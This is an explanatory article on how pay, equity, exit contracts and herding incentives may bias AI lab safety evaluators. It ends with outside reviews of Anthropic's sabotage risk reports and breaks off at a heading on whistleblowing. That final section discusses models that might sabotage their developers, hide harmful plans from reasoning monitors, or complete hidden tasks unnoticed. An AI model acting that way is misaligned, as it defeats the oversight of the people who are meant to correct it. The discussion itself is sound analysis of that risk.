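# Career incentives and dissenting risk findings by AI lab safety evaluators

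## Who judges risk at AI labs, and how a career can affect the judgement

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), judge how dangerous each new model might be. They assess, for example, whether it could break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it might act against the people who supervise it. For this, they rely on their own staff and on outsiders to whom they give access. Both groups have salaries and future jobs to think about, and employees may also own shares in the company.

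A dissenting or contrarian finding is a judgement of risk that differs from that of the company or most colleagues. At AI labs, it is usually a finding that the danger is higher. An evaluator who reaches such a finding has to decide whether to report it, how firmly and to whom, and the choice may affect their pay, promotion and next job. Economists use the term "career concerns" when people adjust their work according to how it will look to those who later decide their pay, promotion or hiring. Most of the theory predates the AI industry and concerns managers who invest other people's money.

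### Three kinds of evaluator

An internal evaluator is an employee of an AI company whose job includes testing the company's models or reviewing claims about their risk. The company hires evaluators, sets their salaries, decides whether to promote them, and chooses which of their findings to share outside the company.

Outside evaluators don't work for the labs. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, hires, pays and promotes its own researchers, but it needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited access to the same cause. A lab cannot fire a METR researcher, but it could stop giving METR access, and a researcher who cares about METR's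 future has reason to keep that in mind.

When an outside body publishes a risk assessment, it usually writes the text, while the company decides which of its confidential information can be included. In early 2026 METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies approved which non-public information could appear, and METR wrote the rest as it saw fit. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

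An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and said that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, for the French site Clubic, that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI followed in November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, during which departing reviewers may not join a firm they reviewed. The stays at OpenAI are short, lasting four months for six people from Apollo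 Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and six weeks for Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The evaluators' own organisations still pay and promote them, but the company must agree to any longer stay.

A company that cannot veto a report can still have considerable power over it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. An evaluator who dissents under such terms can announce the disagreement but may be unable to show readers why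 they should share it, which makes it less likely that anyone will later credit the evaluator with having been right.

### Where a dissent can enter a release decision

A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 report has a section on AI that automates research and development, in which the company argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR (2026) published a review of that section in May.

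An evaluator can object well before anyone drafts such a report. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, known as checkpoints, during training, and OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Until recently, though, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research criticises this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) and points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Timing also matters for careers. An evaluator who objects in the middle of training may be asking the company only for an adjustment, whereas one who raises the same objection a few days before launch is asking colleagues to postpone a date they have been working towards for months.

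The next chance to raise an objection comes with the draft of the risk report and any internal review of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a version of the report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An Anthropic employee's objection could therefore have reached METR through the draft even if it was never made public. The outside review is the last formal chance, though the company decides whether to release the model. When the review appears months after the report, as METR's did, it mostly affects later models and the company's reputation.

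### How employers infer ability

Bengt Holmström published the standard model of career concerns in 1999. A worker's output in any period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total. They use it to revise their estimate of the worker's ability, and competition among them makes the next wage follow that estimate. The worker therefore puts in extra effort now to look more able later. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so a worker who stopped making it would look less able than he or she is. As the record grows longer, each new result changes the estimate less. According to *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, career concerns are also stronger the further a worker is from retirement, because a better reputation can then raise the worker's pay for more years.

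The employers Holmström describes learn from results, and judgements of catastrophic risk produce few. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe from a model at 1%, an evaluator puts it at 5%, and the model is released without a catastrophe. That outcome had a probability of 99% on the company's estimate and 95% on the evaluator's, so an observer who began at even odds between them should now favour the company by 51 to 49. After ten such releases without a catastrophe, the odds are about 60 to 40. Yet even if the evaluator is right about all ten models, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 60%. A correct dissenter is therefore more likely than not to look slightly worse than the company after all ten releases. Employers who want to judge the evaluator sooner must rely on other evidence, such as what other experts said or what the evaluator's manager thinks.

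### Why being wrong alone costs more

Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Scharfstein and Stein (1990) formalised this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showing that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers and ignore substantial private information. This can be rational for the managers even though it is wasteful for society.

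Moreno de Barreda (2011) works through the argument in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides. Manager A decides whether to invest, and manager B decides after watching A. The investment is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Each manager is either smart or dumb, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Each receives a private signal, which is right more often than not for a smart manager and right half the time for a dumb one. If both are smart, they receive the same signal because they see the same evidence. Each manager cares only about how smart he or she will seem to employers once the result is known.

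To put numbers into her formulas, suppose that half of all managers are smart and that a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time. If A follows the signal and turns out to be right, employers raise the probability that A is smart from 50% to 62%. If A turns out to be wrong, they lower it to 29%. A does best by being honest. Now suppose that A declines to invest, which reveals a bad signal, while B has received a good one. The two signals cancel, so B considers success and failure equally likely. The table shows how likely employers will think it is that B is smart, if they expect B to act on B's own signal.

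| B's choice | B turns out right | B turns out wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, against A | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Declines, like A | 65% | 46% | 56% |

B copies A because disagreeing hurts B even when B is right. Two smart managers would have received the same signal, so if A and B disagree, at least one of them must be dumb. B is rated only slightly higher for being right alone (53%) than for being wrong along with A (46%). Employers who understand this stop drawing conclusions from B's choice, and B's information is lost.

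Scharfstein and Stein thought this result depended on smart people making the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that it does not, except when success and failure start out equally likely. In that case, if the managers' signals are independent, B is indifferent between copying and dissenting. With any other starting odds, B has a preference. Suppose everyone initially thinks success is 60% likely, and A invests. B's bad signal cancels A's good one, which puts B back at 60%. B's expected reputation is then 48% from investing and 42% from declining, so B invests, even if failure would be so costly that the investment loses money on average at those odds. For an AI evaluator, a long run of models that did no great harm similarly tilts the starting odds towards "low risk". An evaluator who cares most about looking able will then lean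 towards that finding, even when the possible harm is large enough to justify caution.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also distinguish this from statistical herding, in which a person who is trying to be right follows others because their combined evidence outweighs his or her own. An internal evaluator who drops an objection after learning what six colleagues found may be doing this, and the two kinds of herding can look the same from outside.

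An established reputation may partly protect evaluators from pressure to agree with their peers. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome damages them less. Decision makers herd more when experts have highly correlated information, as reviewers of a single risk report do because they all read the same test results.

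### Reporting what the boss believes

The herding models concern an outside labour market, while *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) concerns a worker and a supervisor inside a firm. In the model, the firm wants the worker to investigate something but cannot observe the worker's effort. It can compare the worker's report with the supervisor's own imperfect impression of the answer. If the firm rewards agreement, the worker has a reason to investigate, because the supervisor's impression is partly accurate and careful findings will tend to be close to it. But the worker also has a reason to guess what the supervisor thinks and shade the report in that direction.

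In Prendergast's model, conformity is a by-product of the firm's attempt to get people to work, and it arises even though no one dislikes bad news. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that firms must trade effort against honesty, showing that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get both. Their result matters for anyone drafting such a contract, but it helps little where a manager promotes people on a general impression of their judgement. Catastrophic risks seldom produce outcomes against which to check an evaluator's judgement, so a general impression may be most of what the manager has.

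A newcomer may have the opposite incentive. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to appear to be a fast learner. Because fast learners have good information early and act on it, the manager at first exaggerates what his or her own information shows. Later, a large change of course would suggest that the earlier decisions were poor, so the manager responds too little to new evidence. Prendergast and Stole derive both effects from the wish to look competent alone, without special assumptions about how rewards rise with reputation.

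Applied to AI labs, their model suggests that a new evaluator might overstate a danger to stand out, and that one who has signed several reassuring reports might be slow to sign an alarming one. An established critic might likewise be slow to concede that an AI model is safe. Theory alone does not settle whether junior people dissent too little or too much, because that depends on whether employers want reliability or quick insight, and on whether they punish an error more when nobody else made it. Researchers have measured this among stock analysts.

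### An invented example

Career concerns can influence an evaluator even when nobody makes a threat. In an example with invented figures, an internal evaluator believes that a model is more dangerous than the company's draft report says. Pressing the objection carries a 20% chance of losing $1,000,000 in salary, shares and later job offers, which is an expected loss of $200,000. It also carries a 2% chance of public vindication worth $500,000 to the evaluator's career, which is an expected gain of $10,000. Staying silent costs nothing. The table shows what happens when the two probabilities change.

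| Chance of the loss | Chance of vindication | Expected loss | Expected gain | Net result of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | $200,000 | $10,000 | −$190,000 |
| 2% | 2% | $20,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| 20% | 30% | $200,000 | $150,000 | −$50,000 |
| 2% | 30% | $20,000 | $150,000 | +$130,000 |

Strong protection against retaliation alone brings the evaluator only close to breaking even, and a much better chance of recognition alone still leaves an expected loss. With both, the evaluator can expect to gain from dissenting. Because the possible loss is twice the possible gain, an expected gain requires vindication to be more than twice as likely as the loss. If the risk of loss is 20%, the chance of being publicly proved right must exceed 40%, which is a lot to expect for a warning about a rare event. If the risk is 2%, the chance only has to exceed 4%.

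The example leaves out several factors. Most people dislike a small chance of a ruinous loss more than its expected value suggests, which makes dissent harder. Staying silent can also hurt an evaluator if the danger later becomes real and people ask who knew. And many evaluators took the job because they care about the outcome. An evaluator who would give up more than $190,000 to have spoken honestly will speak even in the top row. The table also omits the harm that a warning might prevent for everyone else, because preventing it does not benefit the evaluator's career.

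### Pressure, selection and honest disagreement

The models above all describe pressure, where a person with a given belief reports something milder (or, for the ambitious newcomer, something stronger) because of the consequences. Selection affects who makes the judgement in the first place. If people who think advanced AI is very dangerous decline to join a lab, leave after a year or two, or fail to get hired, those who remain could report exactly what they believe and their reports would still lean towards low risk. Selection could also run the other way, since a safety team may attract people who worry more than most. Either way, protecting employees from dismissal would help people who are holding back, but it wouldn't change the findings of a team whose members sincerely agree. That would require changing who does the hiring or bringing in outside reviewers.

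Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models another way that people in an organisation can come to agree. They choose how to interpret and recall public signals about their future prospects, and the whole organisation can end up in collective denial. Employees whose savings depend on a company's success might sincerely come to discount bad news about its product. Promising to protect dissenters would not lead these employees to speak up, because they would no longer disagree.

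Careful people with no money at stake can also disagree about risk when the evidence is ambiguous. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. An evaluator whose view ends up close to the company's has therefore not necessarily yielded to pressure.

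A lack of published dissent cannot by itself show that a company suppressed any. If four independent reviewers assess a model that really is low-risk, and each has a 5% chance of honestly concluding otherwise, all four will agree with the company about 81% of the time. If the company silenced every objection, every report would be unanimous. A reader who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should therefore raise the probability of suppression only to about 55% after seeing one unanimous report. Twenty unanimous reports in a row would be much stronger evidence, since honest reviewers would produce such a run less than 2% of the time. But these figures assume that the rate of honest dissent is known and that reviewers' errors are independent, which they are not when reviewers work from the same test results.

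Dissent can also be dropped from a report before publication for good reasons. The company may correct the draft after an evaluator objects, or the evaluator may withdraw the objection after seeing better evidence. But the final report would look the same if the evaluator had withdrawn the objection after a conversation about promotion. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the early drafts, the objections to them and the reasons for each change, ideally from periods when the evaluators' incentives differed.

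## Pay, shares and exit terms of safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

The hypothetical evaluator in the last section stood to lose $1,000,000 by dissenting. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $1.7 million by refusing to promise that he would never criticise the company. His case is the best-documented example of an AI company making departing employees' money depend on their silence. Safety staff have had much larger sums at stake since then.

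### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI then paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which gave holders a claim on the company's future profits. The units vested over time, so employees had to stay to earn them. Because OpenAI was not publicly traded, holders could usually sell their units only through tender offers, which are share sales that the company organises.

Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024. OpenAI's standard exit papers included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and signers also had to keep the promise secret. Kokotajlo declined to sign. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people, and that the equity he thought he was giving up would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. The $1.7 million figure for that equity comes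 from his interview with the New York Times in June 2024.

Kelsey Piper made the terms public in Vox on May 17, 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, announced they were leaving. She reported that departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all of their vested equity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that staff had already spent about a month correcting the paperwork.

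Piper published some of the documents on May 22. Under one termination letter from the personnel department, the departing employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. The April 2023 founding papers for the entity that held staff equity gave OpenAI broad power to cancel a former employee's units or exclude the person from tender offers. Altman had signed these papers, though his signature does not prove that he had read the clause. In two cases the exit agreement expired after seven days. When one departing employee asked for another week, a company representative refused.

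On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to disparage the company, except where the promise bound both sides, and said it was removing the clause from its standard papers. Kokotajlo therefore stood to keep the equity he had expected to lose. In June, after CNBC reported that former employees faced worse terms than current ones in tender offers, OpenAI said it would treat the two groups alike.

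OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat could still have worked, because departing employees had only a week or two to decide and could not know whether the company would carry it out. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether a former safety researcher who didn't criticize OpenAI was content or contractually barred from criticizing it. However, the terms applied to departing employees generally, and Kokotajlo's complaint was about how OpenAI would behave in future. He did not allege that the company had suppressed a particular test result.

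### A Right to Warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six of them, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any regulation. They asked companies to accept four commitments:

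- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits;
- to set up an anonymous channel through which staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risk after other channels have failed.

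The letter's last request is the most demanding. It addresses the confidentiality agreements that staff sign on joining, which OpenAI's reversal in May had not changed. Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement, but his confidentiality agreement still bound him. He could say that he distrusted OpenAI, but he could not freely publish the internal evidence that might have persuaded others. OpenAI responded to the letter by defending its safety record and pointing to its existing anonymous hotline. California legislators later wrote part of what the signatories wanted into law.

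Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since June. He added that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern. The difference from OpenAI matters because severance is extra money offered on departure, whereas vested equity is pay the employee has already earned.

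### What the shares are worth now

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is an average of about $44 million each, but the total may include the stake of the seven founders, who have pledged 80% of their equity. The pledge is worth $112 billion at the offer price, so their whole stake is worth about $140 billion. If the $232 billion includes that stake, everyone else holds about $17 million on average, and recent recruits presumably hold far less than early ones. These totals do not separate safety staff from other employees.

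Most of this wealth was not available at once. Under the lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after the listing, most holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to 365, though earlier release is possible after certain financial results (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). On the first day of trading, directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, except the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, according to the prospectus cited in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Even so, many employees could not sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

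An evaluator who finds something alarming during the lock-up therefore has most of their wealth in a stock whose price the finding could lower. Even where the lock-up allows sales, the evaluator can't legally sell before the finding is public, because US law forbids employees to trade on important information that the public does not have. Once the lock-up ends, evaluators can reduce this conflict of interest by selling shares at ordinary times. They also won't need a tender offer to sell, so Anthropic will lose a form of leverage over former staff that OpenAI had in 2024.

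OpenAI was still preparing its own listing in September 2026. In its October 2025 tender offer, current and former staff who had held their shares for at least two years sold about $6.6 billion of them at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock-based pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. In December 2025 it also reported that the company had dropped a rule under which new recruits earned no equity until they had stayed six months. A recruit who discovers a serious problem in the first few weeks therefore no longer has to stay quiet for six months to leave with any equity, although each further month of service still brings more shares.

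### Pledged shares

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, Canelakes reported. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff pledge and one for each share that newer staff pledge. According to one employee, the limits are half of a person's equity for longer-serving staff and a quarter for newer staff.

Pledging shares to charity leaves an employee with less personal wealth that depends on the company's success, but the match increases the amount that charities stand to lose if the share price falls. Suppose an evaluator with $4 million in shares pledges half of them and receives the three-for-one match. The evaluator keeps $2 million, and charities are due to receive $8 million. If a warning then delays a model and the share price falls by 5%, the evaluator loses $100,000 and the charities lose $400,000. Without the pledge, the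 evaluator would have lost $200,000 and the charities nothing. An evaluator who cares as much about the charities as about personal wealth therefore has more reason to want the share price to stay high after making the pledge. The same fall would also cost Anthropic's employees together more than $11 billion, and an evaluator might well think about that before meeting with them.

The founders' pledges do even less to remove a conflict of interest, because the founders could still keep the money. In its listing documents, Anthropic describes the pledges as non-binding, "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

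### Should an evaluator hold equity?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risks of advanced AI, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help shape Claude's character. His job includes judging whether the principles Anthropic trains into Claude are sound. In the public discussion of his announcement, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The commenter argued that someone in that job should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if their evaluation suggested that further training or release would be unsafe.

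Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He wrote that it could bias a safety evaluation, and could also lead someone who sees the danger clearly to prefer what is good for shareholders. He thought it applied to all employees, and most of all to the company's leaders, who have more shares and more influence. Refusing equity would help considerably, although an employee might still keep quiet to protect a cash salary. He weighed the benefit of refusing against what he could donate, financial security, his family and the freedom to fund his own work later. He planned to accept the equity for now and keep the question open, giving it up if his view of the downsides changed. He also pointed out that he would have a conflict before any shares vested, because he would receive them only if he stayed.

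Another Anthropic employee wrote that equity had almost no effect on his decisions. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he did not notice himself thinking about his shares. He considered his friends, his colleagues and a secure, high-status job to be much larger sources of bias. A reader rightly objected that people are often unaware of what influences them, and the employee granted that outsiders had no reason to take his word. But Bénabou's model of groupthink supports his point about colleagues. If the employee is right, paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would remove only the smaller part of the problem.

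Participants also disagreed about who finds a warning credible. Inside the company, an employee who calls for a delay may be more persuasive for admitting that it will hurt everyone's shares, including the employee's own. Outsiders find it hard to judge what is in a company's interest, and many suspect that talk of catastrophe is a way of selling AI, so they have more reason to trust an evaluator who owns no shares in it.

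Carlsmith distinguished several ways to remove safety staff's direct interest in the share price. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay level with that of other employees. If safety staff gave up their equity and received nothing in exchange, they would take a very large pay cut, and some strong researchers would choose to build more capable models instead. Losing them would weaken the safety team, even if everyone left on it had become more independent.

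### Where else an evaluator can work

Safety researchers have good job prospects elsewhere, so they can risk annoying an employer. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. In February 2026 it hired a researcher from Anthropic for the post. The move shows how easily an experienced person can change employers, but also that the best-paid openings are at other AI companies. An evaluator who becomes known for holding up releases at one of these companies may look less attractive to the next.

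METR offers an alternative without that drawback, and describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs. Business Insider visited its office in August 2026, and 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) retold the report in Chinese. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and still could not find enough people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI in 2022, wanted a team many times larger than its 35 members and said the main constraint was talent rather than money. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its pay was close to the companies' but came without stock. He expected more lab employees to apply if governments set clear rules for the work.

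The missing stock is plausibly part of the explanation. At $503,000 a year, a METR researcher would need about 35 years to earn the $17 million that an average Anthropic employee may hold. But an employee who leaves Anthropic keeps their vested shares and gives up only those still to come. The listing may therefore make it easier for someone who joined years ago to leave, because a person with several million dollars in saleable shares has little need for the next grant. A recent recruit, with most of their shares unvested, has more to lose.

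Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions raised in auditing an AI company. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would increase demand for auditors by requiring independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. More jobs at auditing bodies would give dissenting evaluators an alternative to relying on another lab's goodwill for work. But while qualified people are scarce, those bodies will have to recruit mainly from the companies they audit.

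### People who resigned in public

Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse of its models. He resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't describe any decision Anthropic had got wrong or any finding it had ignored. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and noted that he had not been its head of safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers also left OpenAI publicly that week.

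Jacob Coxon's resignation that September drew far more attention. In posts quoted by MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six. Giving them up made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. Coxon, who was not an evaluator, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model,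 according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*.

The most informative response came from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Two months before the listing, he publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI labs had already signed a joint warning that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it, 金融界 reported. General warnings like these seem to carry little career risk at these companies, perhaps because so many colleagues share the view. It may be riskier for an evaluator to insist that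 a particular model due for release next week is more dangerous than the company's draft report acknowledges.

A dispute at OpenAI came closer to that situation, though it concerned the economy rather than a model's dangers. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 and wrote in a parting message, later reported by Wired, that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Wired's sources said that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but should also build solutions, because it was itself bringing AI into the world. If Wired's sources are right, unwelcome results had become harder to publish even though no one had threatened a researcher's pay.

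Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic under Hubinger, left about two weeks before Coxon's posts ended. He soon announced a move to METR, an organisation that reviews Anthropic's risk reports. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was joining him there to investigate cases in which AI systems depart from human instructions. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He reported that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building but believed that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. He wanted companies to disclose more about their progress and their accidents, and to let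 independent assessors check their safety practices. He did not accuse Anthropic of suppressing a finding.

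## Anthropic's internal reviews of its own risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager at Anthropic, has also reviewed the company's official claims about risk. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published several reports on the risks posed by its own models. Employees who had not written the reports reviewed some of them, and METR, an outside organization, reviewed parts of them. The reviewers disputed Anthropic's reasoning far more often than its conclusions.

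### The pilot report of October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Samuel Bowman and Misha Wagner, with Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky, assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers' intentions in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The model was Anthropic's most capable when they began drafting. They concluded that this "sabotage risk" was very low but not completely negligible.

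The report was a practice run. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable, would require such a report only for models past a threshold that Opus 4 had not reached, and the model was already in public use. An employee who objected to the report might have embarrassed the colleagues who wrote it but would not have delayed a launch, so dissent was probably less risky for the employee than it would be in a review that a release depended on.

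Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Hubinger had announced the team in January 2024. The company had asked it to look for ways that Anthropic's alignment methods, which are meant to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, could fail. The team is part of Anthropic's alignment research staff, so Ziegler and Hubinger were judging the work of colleagues in their own field, for an employer in which they might also own shares.

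Anthropic showed the review team every passage it removed from the public version of the report and asked for comments on the removals (Anthropic, 2025). Technical staff across the company could read those passages too, so many other employees could also object.

Ziegler and Hubinger endorsed the report's assessment of the risk level, but doubted some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, the report's lead author described their review as basically a critique. The review team had checked the facts and analyzed many of the results itself. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. The lead author called the team independent, which was true in the sense that its members had not drafted the report.

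Bowman and colleagues, who wrote the report, agreed with most of the criticism from the internal team and METR. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. Anthropic therefore released a critique that they partly rejected, which is mildly reassuring about pressure on the reviewers.

Reviewers can agree on a level of risk more easily when it is expressed as a phrase rather than a number. Anthropic gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the possible routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on one. Two reviewers whose estimates differ by a factor of 50, such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200, could both accept "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low"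 further on. Ten months later, a move between those two phrases counted as a change in one of Anthropic's official ratings.

### Why METR's list of objections got shorter

METR reviewed the pilot in parallel with the internal team. It disagreed mainly about the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they answer. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitors that read the reasoning would probably detect a harmful plan. METR replied that a model might pursue bad aims with little or no deliberation, and so write nothing incriminating, especially if training had penalised it for admitting to such aims. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the report, but METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage.

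The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 minor and 6 significant in an earlier draft. METR calls an issue significant if it casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the report's key conclusion.

The drop from 23 issues to 12 could mean that Anthropic fixed the report, that METR softened its criticism, or both. METR says the published report addressed many of the issues it had raised and that Anthropic answered others in conversation or in writing, which suggests the first explanation. Some of the final 12 issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have come off the list.

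A count of issues cannot rule out that METR's reviewers softened their criticism. For two months a small METR team discussed the report with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. A reviewer in such a conversation may drop a point because of a good answer, or to stay on good terms with people whose cooperation METR needs. Anthropic read the finished review before publication and asked for no changes. METR says it did not alter its conclusions or tone because of that check, but this assurance does not cover the earlier discussions. METR has published nothing to suggest that its reviewers held back.

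METR asked Anthropic how much training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR still kept a significant objection on the subject in its published review.

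In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and published both its initial review and an updated one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the two significant and six minor objections that METR dropped after Anthropic revised the text. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning, one stage of training, as the main way a model could acquire dangerous goals, when other stages might also produce them. The list lets readers compare each dropped objection with the revised report and judge whether the revision answers it.

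METR downgraded one significant objection to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results, which readers cannot see, from a scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had also told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though a basic manual check had found nothing more worrying among them. Anthropic staff disclosed other unflattering facts, including methodological problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, which meant the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR therefore worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

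### What METR asked about whistleblowing

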